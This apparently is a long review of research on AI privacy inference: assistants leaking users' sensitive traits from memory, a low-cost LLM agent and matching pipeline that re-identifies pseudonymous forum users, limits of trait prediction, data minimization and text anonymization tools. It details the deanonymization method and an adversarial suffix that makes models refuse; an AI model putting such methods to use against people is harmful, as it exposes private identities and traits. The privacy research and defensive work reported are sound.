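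In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with five current models. They invented ten users and gave the assistant a memory of 27 everyday facts about each. They then added three records that pointed to one sensitive trait, such as pregnancy, Judaism or financial distress, and had the assistant answer a routine message about travel, meals or a meeting. Another model read the reply and guessed the user's private traits. The researchers counted only tasks that the assistant could complete without using the sensitive records. They also repeated each test without those records and subtracted the guesses that still came up.

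The table gives the results when the assistant had instructions not to overshare sensitive information.

| Assistant | Reply names the trait | Reader's first guess is right, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol (OpenAI) | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Sonnet-5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash (Google) | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek) | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 (Meta) | 14.7% | 33.4% |

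Three of the five models almost never named the trait, but their replies still exposed it in 13% to 21% of cases. Without the privacy instruction, GPT-6.1-Sol's replies exposed it in 36%. Giving that model more time to reason cut the share of replies that named the trait from 18% to 5%, but cut correct guesses only from 42% to 35%. In another test, the researchers removed the name of the condition from the assistant's memory but left the surrounding facts, such as a tax record listing insulin and a glucose monitor. With the privacy instruction, removing the name lowered the share of correct guesses only from 21.0% to 20.6%.

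The percentages probably overstate how often a single exchange would reveal a private trait. Huang and colleagues generated five replies for each case and counted a leak if any one exposed the trait. The reader was also a model instructed to look for private traits. A hotel clerk would rarely look as hard, but a company that runs incoming mail through a model could.

### Re-identification before language models

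Re-identification is harder than inferring a trait, because the attacker has to pick one person out of many. The 33-bit calculation suggests that a few ordinary facts can be enough, and older experiments support this. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites three. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that zip code, birth date and sex together single out 87% of Americans. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov took anonymous ratings that Netflix had released and matched them to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a handful of films per person. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points in place and time single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

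These methods need structured data, such as two tables that both list films and ratings. Forum posts lack that structure, and a human investigator might spend hours trying to identify the person behind one account. People who posted under pseudonyms were therefore fairly safe unless somebody cared enough to pay for that work. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models remove this protection.

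### Finding a name on the open web

The first experiment used Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. To be able to check the answers, the researchers chose 338 users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized each user's posts, removing details that led straight to the person, such as web addresses, account names and software projects. It kept employers, hobbies, demographic details and colleagues' names. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

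The agent identified 226 of the 338, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were right, and it almost always declined to answer in the remaining cases. On Reddit, it identified 13 of 25 academics and named the wrong person for 5. It identified only 9 of 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice, with 1 mistake. Lermen and colleagues suggest that many of the career posts were about software work in general and mentioned no employer or project that would set the writer apart.

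The test closest to a real attack involved people who had been promised some privacy. Anthropic had removed some identifying details from interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI, then published them. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It proposed 11 names, and they judged 9 to be correct after checking by hand, though they can't be certain. An earlier attack by Tianshi Li had identified 6 of 24. Nine out of 33 is well below the rate for Hacker News, but these scientists had not linked their interviews to their names, and Anthropic had already edited the transcripts.

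### Matching accounts in large collections

An agent that searches the web gives one answer per person, and it is hard to tell how much of its success comes from the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that compares two fixed collections of profiles. It works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts identifying details from each person's posts.
2. The system turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, such that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then picks out the candidates closest to the target.
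3. A language model compares these candidates with the target and chooses one or none. In some tests a stronger model checks the choice.
4. The system ranks its matches by confidence, and the attacker ignores those below a chosen threshold.

The threshold sets the balance between precision and recall. A high one gives fewer wrong names but misses more people.

In the main test, the attacker started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, the system found 45.1% of them. That is about 445 people, with four or five wrong matches. An adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1%, or one person. It did put the right account first for 5.1% of the targets, but it could not tell its good matches from its bad ones. The embedding search alone reached 4.4%, so most of the gain came from having a model read and compare the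 candidates. (Elsewhere, in an analysis of how results change with scale, the paper gives 33.0% for the same pool and precision, and it doesn't explain the difference.)

The second test shows how much matching depends on the amount of data. Lermen and colleagues studied 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films both in the site's main film community and in at least one of five smaller ones. They treated the two sets of posts as separate accounts and reduced each to a list of films, opinions and dates. The table shows how many users the system matched, grouped by the number of films that appeared in both lists.

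| Films in both lists | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

Taste in films, one of the least sensitive kinds of personal data, was enough to match nearly half of the users with ten or more films in common. Those users made up only 2.5% of the sample, and the system missed 97% of the people with a single shared film. The amount of available data still made a great difference, even to a strong model, though people who mention more films may also write about each in more detail, which could explain part of the difference.

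In a third test, the researchers split Reddit users' comment histories into an earlier and a later half, separated by a year. This resembles someone abandoning one account and opening another. The system had to match 5,000 earlier halves with a pool of 10,000 later ones. It found 67% of the matches when 90% of the pairs it proposed were correct, and 38% when 99% were correct. The older method found less than 0.5% at either level of precision.

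### Larger pools and missing matches

The task gets harder as the pool of candidates grows, but only slowly. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidate accounts to 55% with 89,000, the paper's largest real pool. Each tenfold increase lowered recall by roughly 9 points. If that trend continued, recall would be about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million. Nobody has tested this, and recall could fall faster once a pool contains many people with the same job, city and hobbies. Lermen and colleagues make a similar projection for Reddit, about 35% with a million candidates, and advise reading it with large margins of error.

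The results above also assume that every target has an account in the pool. Most people on LinkedIn have never posted on Hacker News, and each of them is a chance for the system to name a stranger. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match in the pool. Among those targets, TPR is recall and FMR is the share for whom the attacker picks the wrong account. Among targets without a match, FPIR is the share for whom the attacker names an account.

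Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker names the right account for 50% of the people who have one, a wrong account for another 2% of them, and an account for 1% of the people who have none. Precision, the share of named accounts that are correct, is 96% (0.50/0.52) if everyone has an account. With the same system, it falls to 82% if 1 in 10 people have an account and 33% if 1 in 100 do.

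An attacker can compensate by raising the threshold. Using the split Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues estimate that a system could still find about 9% of the people who have a match, at 90% precision, even if only 1 target in 10,000 has one. Their test was too small to support this estimate. To reach that precision, the system could make at most about one false alarm per million people without a match, and the test included only 5,000 such people. Even if the system made no false alarms among them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6 in 10,000, which would put precision below 2%.

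### How far the results apply to careful users

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their test users were easy to identify. The people in the Hacker News experiments had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they had little reason to hide where they worked or studied. Removing the links afterward does not make their posts resemble those of someone who wanted to stay anonymous. The split Reddit accounts belong to people who may have wanted privacy, but both halves come from one account, and a person with a secret second account may behave differently on it.

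The researchers therefore expect recall to be lower in practice, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over. Even if they are right, precision would fall. At the 90% setting in the LinkedIn test, the system correctly identified about 535 people and made about 59 wrong matches. If users were more careful and it correctly identified only 100, with the same 59 wrong matches, only 63% of its matches would be right.

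The models may also have seen some of the posts during training. Lermen and colleagues suspect that the training data included Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn. They point out that recall at 99% precision in the LinkedIn test rose from 36% to 45% when the model spent longer reasoning. This suggests that memorization doesn't fully explain the results, though it doesn't show how much memorization contributed.

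### The falling cost of an investigation

Lermen and colleagues' system relies on the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice, such as an employer mentioned in one post and a hometown in another. They don't present it as better than a good detective, and they see the lower cost as the main change. Their agent experiments cost less than $2,000 in total and produced 257 identifications that they judged correct, or under $8 per identification.

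Other groups report similar savings. Staab and colleagues estimated in 2023 that GPT-4 inferred traits 240 times as fast as human labelers and at a hundredth of the cost. AutoProfiler took about 30 seconds and 59 cents per Twitter profile, for work that Du and colleagues estimate would take a person an hour. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a person's name and employer or university. It compiled a profile from public sources in under ten minutes, for less than $3, with over 90% of the facts correct. Someone who has just unmasked an account could use such an agent as the next step, though the agent's own work isn't re-identification because it starts with the name.

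Trying to name the people behind 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000, at $1 to $4 per attempt. Hardly anyone would have paid investigators to do that by hand. A government looking for dissidents or a company matching forum posts to its customers could now afford to try every account and keep only the high-confidence matches. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI providers could reliably block such use, because each step looks like ordinary summarizing, searching or ranking.

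## Where inference fails

Some legal scholars have drawn a sweeping conclusion from results like these. Paul Ohm and Scott Peppet asked in 2016 what would follow if every fact about a person revealed every other fact about them. Daniel Solove has argued that the law should stop giving sensitive data special treatment and regulate harm and risk instead.

In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) use the phrase "everything from everything" for the belief that AI can infer any kind of information from any data. They define privacy nihilism as abandoning data categories such as health or religion in privacy law because of this belief. Nissenbaum had earlier warned with Solon Barocas that inference threatens privacy, and she still holds that view. She and Engelmann dispute only the claim that AI's power to infer is unlimited.

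### Conceptual overfitting

Engelmann and Nissenbaum mainly criticize the boldest inference studies for "conceptual overfitting", in which developers take a complex idea, such as depression, and fit it to whatever data they have, even if those data capture little of what the idea means. They find this at three stages of building a model.

The failure begins with data collection, where developers use whatever data is easy to get, whether or not it is relevant to what they want to infer. A typical project gathers everything on the profiles of social media users who state their political party, then trains a model to classify other users by their resemblance to them. The developers don't have to define political orientation in advance or explain why a person's number of friends should be related to it.

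The next stage is labeling, which supplies the answers a model learns from. To label race in photographs, annotation companies give workers a fixed list of categories and usually settle disagreements by majority vote, so the model learns how most annotators saw a face. In a study of depression, Andrew Reece and Christopher Danforth paid online workers to fill in a questionnaire, then matched the results to the colors in their Instagram photos. A clinician would combine such a questionnaire with interviews, examinations and a medical history. Other projects chain inferences, for example from a phone's motion data to walking, and from walking to an emotion. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this "proxy hopping" and point out that the errors compound. If each of two independent steps is right 80% of the time, both are right only 64% of the time.

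When developers evaluate a model, they report an accuracy score, but nobody has established how high is high enough. Engelmann and Nissenbaum ask whether a model "works" if it can tell Democrats from Republicans by their faces 72% of the time. Developers also usually choose the test data, so the score may not hold for people outside that data.

They conclude that lawmakers should keep data categories but stop relying on them alone. They accept that AI undermines rules that protect only sensitive data, and they regard adding more data to the sensitive list as a stopgap. They prefer Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which a flow of information is judged by the norms of its setting. These norms cover the information's subject, sender, recipient and type, and the conditions on which it moves. The American health privacy law HIPAA already works partly this way, since it sets who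 may receive health information and what they may do with it.

The charge of conceptual overfitting applies to some inferences more than others. A shop can notice that pregnant women buy unscented lotion without having a theory of pregnancy, and a birth eventually shows whether its guess was right. Ordinary data also contains traces of a person's home address and employer, and someone can check those inferences. In the study that inferred depression from photo colors, however, the only "right answer" was a questionnaire score. Inferences about future events have clear answers, but the data may not contain those answers yet.

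### The arithmetic of rare traits

Even a trait that someone can check is hard to infer reliably if few people have it. Suppose 5% of people have a trait, and a test correctly flags 80% of those who have it (its sensitivity, or recall) and correctly clears 80% of those who don't (its specificity). Among 10,000 people, 500 have the trait and the test flags 400 of them. It also flags 1,900 of the 9,500 who don't have it, so only 400 of its 2,300 positive calls, or 17%, are right.

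| Sensitivity | Specificity | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 325 | 3,325 | 9% |
| 80% | 80% | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| 95% | 95% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 95% | 99% | 475 | 95 | 83% |

The first row comes from *How accurate is your gaydar?* (2011), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. People in experiments guessed strangers' sexual orientation correctly about 65% of the time, but half of the strangers were gay. If 5% of the population is gay, a guess of "gay" about a random person, made with the same accuracy, is right 9% of the time.

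These figures limit what one test can establish about one person. But the 80% test still produces a list on which the trait is more than three times as common as in the population, which may be enough for an advertiser. Someone who needs more certainty can add independent clues or keep only the people with the highest scores.

### Predicting events that have not happened

The best-known test of prediction from rich personal data is the Fragile Families Challenge. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave 160 teams data from a long-running survey of children born in large American cities around 2000. The data covered birth to age 9, and the teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, which VentureBeat's *AI is bad at predicting GPA* lists as school grades, grit, eviction, job training, layoffs and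 material hardship. The best entries were not very accurate and only slightly better than a simple benchmark. The size of the error depended strongly on the family.

Six years later, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 484 outcomes from the same survey, with up to 15,160 models for each. It measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for doing no better than predicting the average for everyone. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

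A few outcomes were much more predictable, including whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), height (0.62) and household income (0.53). These outcomes change slowly or follow from earlier measurements. For height, a model that used only the child's sex and height percentile at age 9 did about as well as the best of the thousands of models. The low median may partly reflect the small sample of 2,121 families and the conventional methods, which did not include language models.

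More data and newer methods have helped with some outcomes. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) trained a model on detailed Danish records of health, work and income. It beat earlier methods by a wide margin on outcomes from early death to aspects of personality. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) wrote out the lives of about 65,000 Germans as text and fine-tuned a language model on them. Given part of a life, the model predicted the type of the next recorded event correctly 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for XGBoost, a standard method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, against 15.0% for XGBoost. The language model's advantage was mostly in timing. Some events also follow almost automatically from the one before, such as the end of military service after its start, and these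 raise the overall score above what it would be for less predictable events alone.

The strongest evidence that lives are more predictable than pessimists claim comes from *Large language models predict cognition and education* (Wolfram, 2025), which used short essays by 11-year-olds about their aspirations. The essays alone predicted how far the children would eventually go in education about as well as their teachers' assessments did. Essays, genetic data and teacher assessments together explained 38% of the differences in educational attainment, leaving 62% unexplained, and predicted cognitive ability with an R² of 0.7. The weak results of the Fragile Families Challenge may therefore reflect the limits of survey data as much as the unpredictability of lives.

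*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest with much richer data. In 2024, teams used data from 2020 and earlier to predict which Dutch residents, aged 18 to 45 in 2020, had a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used government records on the whole population, about 6 million people in that age group. The best model identified 64% of those who had a child, and 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did. In the population as a whole, 15% had one. A fine-tuned language model and another model trained on life histories did slightly worse than conventional decision trees.

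Other teams used a much smaller survey that asked people whether they intended to have children. The best survey model identified 66% of the people who had a child, and 91% of the people it predicted would have a child did. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raised these scores, but the winning model that used government records still had larger errors when Sivak and colleagues tested it and the winning survey model on the same people. When they retrained two of the survey models without the answers about intentions, performance dropped substantially.

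The retraining is close to the comparison needed to judge a limit on data, because it covers the same outcome with and without the restricted fact. In this case, the other answers could not replace the missing ones. A rule against asking staff whether they want children would withhold useful information even from an employer with extensive records. However, the government records in the contest excluded prescriptions and medical treatment, which might have revealed more.

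Chance also limits inference, since no data from 2020 can show in which month a couple will conceive. Sivak and colleagues simulated conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure to estimate the best possible score for the government records. Their estimate was between 0.88 and 0.96 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The best model scored 0.59, so better data and models could still improve predictions considerably.

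### Opinions and personality

A model inferring a person's opinions may have little to go on beyond what is typical of similar people. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and had it answer new ones as that person. Its answers were 74.8% accurate, measured by how close they came to the participant's real answers on each question's scale. Accuracy was 74.6% when the model had only 14 demographic facts, such as age, religion and party, and 73.4% when it had no personal information. The 500 answers helped somewhat in telling people apart, raising the average correlation with their real answers from 0.145 to 0.20, which is still weak.

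*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a better result for models built from interviews. On a standard American social survey, these models predicted participants' answers 83% as accurately as the participants themselves reproduced them two weeks later, compared with 74% for models given only demographics. Peng and colleagues object that the interview project's data are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much the interviews had already covered the test questions.

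In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 and three open models complete a 60-item personality questionnaire from a user's Facebook posts. The models' answers were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them. The models did best on people near the middle of the range and often missed those at the extremes. All four models are now old, so this is only weak evidence about current ones.

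### Emotions and sexual orientation

Emotion recognition has a deeper problem, because developers usually train models on what observers think a person feels. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared such models' predictions with speakers' own reports, using a score on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A model that judged from voices how calm or excited speakers were in one set of recordings scored 0.48 against observers' labels but only 0.03 against the speakers' reports. The observers' labels had shown no agreement with those reports.

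Models scored higher, at about 0.3, when judging whether a feeling was positive or negative. The score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when speakers talked about something personally important, although a language model had decided which passages those were. In writing, too, *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) found that language models without task-specific training matched people's disclosed emotions less than 40% of the time.

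Software can also misread faces. In a small user study, *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), people reported feeling attentive eight times while using an AI assistant, and the software classified five of those cases as disgust. The users had probably just looked serious. Eight cases are too few to establish an error rate, but the mistake shows why an employer should not infer a feeling from a frown at a screen. The EU's AI Act bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

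Inferring sexual orientation from photographs is the most disputed case. In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained a model on photos of white Americans, mostly from dating profiles. Shown one photo each of a gay man and a straight man, the model correctly identified which was gay 81% of the time. For women the figure was 71%. Human judges were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women. If the model's scores form bell curves of equal width for gay and straight men, 81% is equivalent to correctly classifying about 73% of each group. If 5% of the men screened were gay, about one in eight of those the model labeled gay would be gay.

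Wang and Kosinski suggested that hormones before birth shape both faces and sexual orientation. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues pointed instead to glasses, makeup, facial hair and the angle of selfies. They found that eight yes-or-no questions about lifestyle and grooming identified lesbian women about as well as Wang and Kosinski's model did from one photo. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019), a master's thesis, reviews the objections and tests several of them. Leuner collected 20,910 dating photos and obtained scores of 68% for men and 77% for women. The scores were still 63% and 72% when a model saw only heavily blurred versions, so colors and brightness carried much of the signal, rather than the shape of the face.

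Leuner found no link between orientation and head angle, a suspected confound, and the models still worked after controlling for two others, glasses and facial hair. The signal in dating photos is therefore real, but its source is unclear. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) argue in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* that the perception of orientation always depends on social context and that there is no pure biological measure of it. The labels are also crude, because Wang and Kosinski recognized only "gay" and "straight", as Stanford CIS points out.

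Whether the model relies on a facial feature such as the jaw or a choice such as a haircut matters to anyone who wants to use it on other images, though it makes little difference to a person whose dating photo exposes them. People choose dating photos to attract partners, and a passport photo or a street camera would capture few of the same choices, so the model may not score as well on those images.

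### Harm from wrong inferences

These failures do not protect the people a model gets wrong. In 2018 Leuner counted at least eight countries where homosexuality or homosexual acts could carry the death penalty. A police force in one of them that trusted a test with 80% accuracy would put 1,900 straight people under suspicion for every 400 gay people it found. Leuner adds that merely believing a government can do this is enough to frighten the people it might target.

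Less extreme errors also do damage. Cantrell and colleagues note that agencies already use predictive models in child protection, criminal justice and medicine. A family that a model wrongly rates as dangerous still has to face the investigation. A wrong inference can also force people to disclose what the law lets them keep private. Suppose an employer wrongly concludes that a woman is pregnant and passes her over for promotion. If she learns of the mistake, she may have to discuss her health to correct it.

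Inaccuracy therefore strengthens the case for limiting collection, because a company that can't infer a fact reliably still gains from asking for it. But it gives no reason to drop rules on how companies and governments use inferences, and better models wouldn't remove the need for those rules. Among the 10,000 people in the earlier example, replacing the 80% test with the 95% test would cut the number wrongly flagged from 1,900 to 475, but it would raise the number whose trait is correctly exposed from 400 to 475.

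## Data minimization: what it removes and what it leaves

Engineers can shrink a dataset in many ways, but only some of them make a hidden trait harder to infer. Staab and colleagues' survey of data minimization in machine learning uses the example of a hospital that has a cloud company train a model on patient records, then uses the model to estimate new patients' risk of a disease. Patient data can leak at six points: while the hospital collects the training records, after it prepares them, while a new patient submits data, after the hospital prepares that data, from storage, and through the finished model. A technique counts as minimization if it leaves an intruder with less information at one or more of these points. Most techniques help at only some of them.

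| Technique | Example | What it protects | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people | Train on 10,000 patients instead of 100,000 | Patients left out of the data | Full records of everyone else |
| Fewer features | Drop each patient's occupation | The dropped field | All other fields in full detail |
| Coarser values | Store an age band instead of a birth date | The exact value | Traits that everyone in a group shares |
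| Noise | Patients' phones randomize some answers before sending them | Individual answers, even from the hospital | Patterns across many patients |
| Shorter retention | Delete records after 90 days | Old records | Recent records and the trained model |
| Training on the device | Phones train the model and send only updates | Raw records, in part | Updates that can reveal records |
| Encrypted computation | Patients encrypt their records, and the model runs on the encrypted data | Records, from whoever runs the model | What the finished model has learned |

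### Fewer people, coarser values, less storage

Training on fewer people does little to prevent inferences about anyone else. Suppose again that 30% of the women on a shop's baby registry buy unscented lotion. The shop can estimate this rate to within about 1 percentage point by studying 10,000 of them, and to within about 3 points by studying 1,000. Lotion is almost as useful a clue with the smaller sample.

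The people who remain in the training data may even face a higher risk. If a developer trains for just as long on fewer records, each record appears more often in training and the model becomes more likely to memorize it. Differential privacy hides individual records in the finished model, but Staab and colleagues point out that the developer then has to collect more records to reach the same accuracy.

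Coarser values mainly make re-identification harder. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of identifying details in it, such as age band and postcode, matches at least k people. If k is 5, someone who knows a patient's age and postcode has at most a 1 in 5 chance of picking the right record. But if all five patients in the group have diabetes, that person learns the diagnosis without knowing which record is whose. Stricter versions require several different diagnoses in each group, or a mix close to that of the whole dataset. These protect the diagnosis better but make the data less useful.

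Keeping data on the device protects privacy less than it seems to. In federated learning, each phone trains the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. Researchers have extracted complete training records from such updates, so developers often add encryption and noise. Even if these protections worked perfectly, the phone could still run the model and send back the result, so a shop could learn that a customer is probably pregnant without receiving her receipts.

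Shorter retention limits what can be inferred about a person's past. A shop that deletes receipts after 90 days instead of ten years holds about 2.5% as many at any time. It can still infer a current pregnancy, but not one that ended in a miscarriage two years ago. Deletion also protects people from better future models, which may be able to infer things from a receipt that today's models cannot.

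### When deleting a field changes nothing

Information theory gives the exact effect of deleting a field. Let S be the sensitive trait, F the field and X the rest of the record. Then:

I(S; X, F) = I(S; X) + I(S; F | X)

The last term is the information that F adds for someone who already knows X, and deleting F removes only that information. If a record still contains a postcode that lies within one city, deleting the city's name removes no information. If F is the sensitive trait itself, deleting it removes only what the other fields don't already reveal about the trait.

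Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers, 300 of them parents, and deletes the field that records who has children. If 290 of the parents receive child benefit in their accounts and nobody else does, the bank can identify those 290 from its payment records without error. Relabeling the payments as "government payment" helps much more than deleting the field if 200 childless customers receive some other government payment. The label would then apply to 490 people, 59% of them parents. That is about twice the 30% among all customers, and a better model might separate the groups again by the amounts or dates of the payments.

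The formula assumes an ideal model. A weak model may not recognize a payment as a sign of children, so deleting the field protects customers from that model even though the information is still in the data. This protection disappears as models improve. In Huang and colleagues' test of AI assistants, deleting the name of a medical condition barely helped because other records still pointed to it. But in the Dutch fertility contest, nothing else in the survey could replace people's stated intentions to have children.

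### Measuring usefulness and leakage together

Many studies measure how much data a system can do without, but far fewer measure what the remaining data reveal. In *What Data is Really Necessary?*, Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025) studied recommender systems, which suggest films or songs based on a user's past choices. They looked for the smallest part of each user's history that kept recommendation quality above a set level. Their own method starts with the full history and repeatedly removes the item that matters least.

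A simple recommender called ItemKNN needed only 16% of the histories in one film dataset, and 49% in a song dataset, to stay within 2% of its full quality. EASE, a stronger recommender, needed between 49% and 67% to do the same, and about 98% or more in all three datasets to lose no quality. The last 2% of EASE's quality therefore required a third to a half of the data. Whether that data is "necessary" under the GDPR depends on how much quality the company may insist on, and the regulation gives no figure.

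The experiment did not measure privacy, and smaller histories may not protect it much. The method keeps the items that best reproduce a user's recommendations, so most of what those recommendations reveal about the user will remain. *Gender In Gender Out* (Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson, 2022) reports that a weak signal about users passes from the training data into a recommender's lists. It also reports that adding user attributes did not always improve the recommendations, so a company could sometimes drop such fields without making its recommendations worse.

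In *Only What's Necessary*, Aslam, Ray and colleagues (2026) measured how reducing video data affects both its usefulness and the private information it leaks. Their system detects unusual events in video from fixed cameras. They reduced the video in several ways. For each version, they retrained the system and trained a second model to recognize private traits, such as gender and skin tone, in the reduced video. The table shows the results for one of their three sets of footage. The detection score is how often the system rates an abnormal moment as more suspicious than a normal one, so 50% is chance.

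| What the models see | Detection score | Private-trait score |
|---|---|---|
| Original video | 92.5% | 70.2% |
| Every tenth frame | 84.8% | 68.2% |
| Lower resolution (reduced by a factor of 4) | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| People blurred | 81.3% | 62.4% |
| People masked out | 70.0% | 59.1% |
| Background removed | 58.3% | 68.2% |
| Every fifth frame, people blurred | 84.3% | 61.4% |

The amount of data removed is a poor guide to the privacy gained. Using only every tenth frame discards most of the footage but lowers the private-trait score by just 2 points. Blurring people lowers it by 8 points but reduces detection slightly more. Removing the background is the worst choice because it nearly ruins detection and protects almost no privacy.

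The comparison has weaknesses. The models always received clips of ten frames, however far apart the frames were, so the private-trait model never had fewer frames to work from. The camera footage had no labels for private traits, so Aslam and colleagues measured leakage on a separate collection of 515 videos. They also don't report what score blind guessing would reach, so it is hard to judge how much leakage a score of 59% represents, and the ranking of the methods is more informative than the scores.

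### Removing names from text

Companies often strip identifying details from text before they train a model on it or send it to one. The usual tools find and mask names, addresses and similar items. Developers used to judge these tools by the share of such items they caught, but that measure treats all items alike. A tool that removes every mention of gender but misses one birth date gets a high score and may still leave the person identifiable.

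In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the risk of re-identification instead. They took realistic combinations of traits from US census data, had a language model write texts about people with those traits, and ran 12 anonymization tools on the texts. Another language model then tried to recover the details. A person counted as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as a name or address, or enough other details that fewer than five people in the United States would likely share them.

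After anonymization, the risk was 44% when the original text gave identifiers in standard form and 69% when it gave them in an unusual form. When the text only hinted at details, most tools did not reduce the risk. Tools based on language models generally did better than traditional ones. Microsoft's Azure service reduced the risk most, but it often deleted harmless text as well. These rates overstate the danger to an average person, because Krčo and colleagues chose people whose details already nearly singled them out.

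The ranking of tools also depends on the language. In *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026), Chew, Yao and colleagues repeated the test in Malaysian English and Bahasa Malaysia, using Malaysian profiles, identity numbers and address formats. The table shows some of their results for texts that state the identifiers. "Text kept" measures overlap with the original, where 1 means unchanged.

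| Tool | English: re-identified | English: text kept | Bahasa Malaysia: re-identified | Bahasa Malaysia: text kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 1.00 | 98% | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, "PII Purifier" prompt | 23% | 0.94 | 29% | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, "Rescriber" prompt | 26% | 0.83 | 23% | 0.77 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 39% | 0.94 | 63% | 0.94 |
| Microsoft Presidio | 45% | 0.82 | 40% | 0.17 |

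The best tools cut the risk by about three quarters but still left roughly one person in four identifiable. Presidio destroyed most of the Bahasa Malaysia text and protected people less well than Claude Haiku, which kept nearly all of it. On English texts that only hinted at details, several tools did much better than the American results suggest. Haiku with the Rescriber prompt, for example, reduced the risk from 35% to 1%. But Chew and colleagues had to strengthen the clues in 61 of those 100 texts by hand before the attacking model could use them, so the hints may have been unusually easy to find and remove.

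These error rates matter legally because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Text counts as anonymous only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person by any available means. Krčo and colleagues note that British guidance now requires organizations to consider what a language model could do. Anonymized text can therefore fall under the law again if models get better at identifying people.

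### Rewriting text to hide a trait

Hiding a writer's age or income is harder than hiding a name, because the clues may be spread over many ordinary sentences. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model infer a trait from a comment and explain its reasoning. Their software identified the words that mattered most, and a model rewrote the text over several rounds to disrupt that reasoning.

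OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly inferred about 70% of the traits from the original synthetic comments. After the comments were rewritten, the closed commercial models tested, including these two, still inferred between 24% and 42%. For comparison, GPT-4 inferred 56% to 62% after Azure masked names and places. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may infer more.

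The effect varied widely by trait. In a test with Llama 2, an older open model, the rewriting cut correct guesses about location from 74% to 7% and about place of birth from 84% to 15%. Correct guesses about income fell only from 51% to 41%, and those about gender fell from 79% to 53%. Yan and colleagues treat the gender result as a sign that anonymization cannot fully protect traits with few possible values. But if the sample included about as many men as women, 53% is close to chance, so the rewriting may have removed nearly all the information about gender.

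The paper's most striking result, attack accuracy below 5%, comes from a different technique, which adds a string of words to the end of the text to make the attacking model refuse to answer. The defender needs access to a model's word probabilities to find the string, which limited the test to open models. If the attacker guesses at random whenever the model refuses, accuracy rises to 13–16%. More importantly, the string removes no information, so an attacker who deletes it or reads the text without a model has the same clues as before.

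### What European regulators ask of developers

In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The guidelines cover companies that scrape the web (copy pages automatically and in bulk) to train generative AI, as well as companies that buy scraped data from others. The consultation closed on October 30, and the text may still change.

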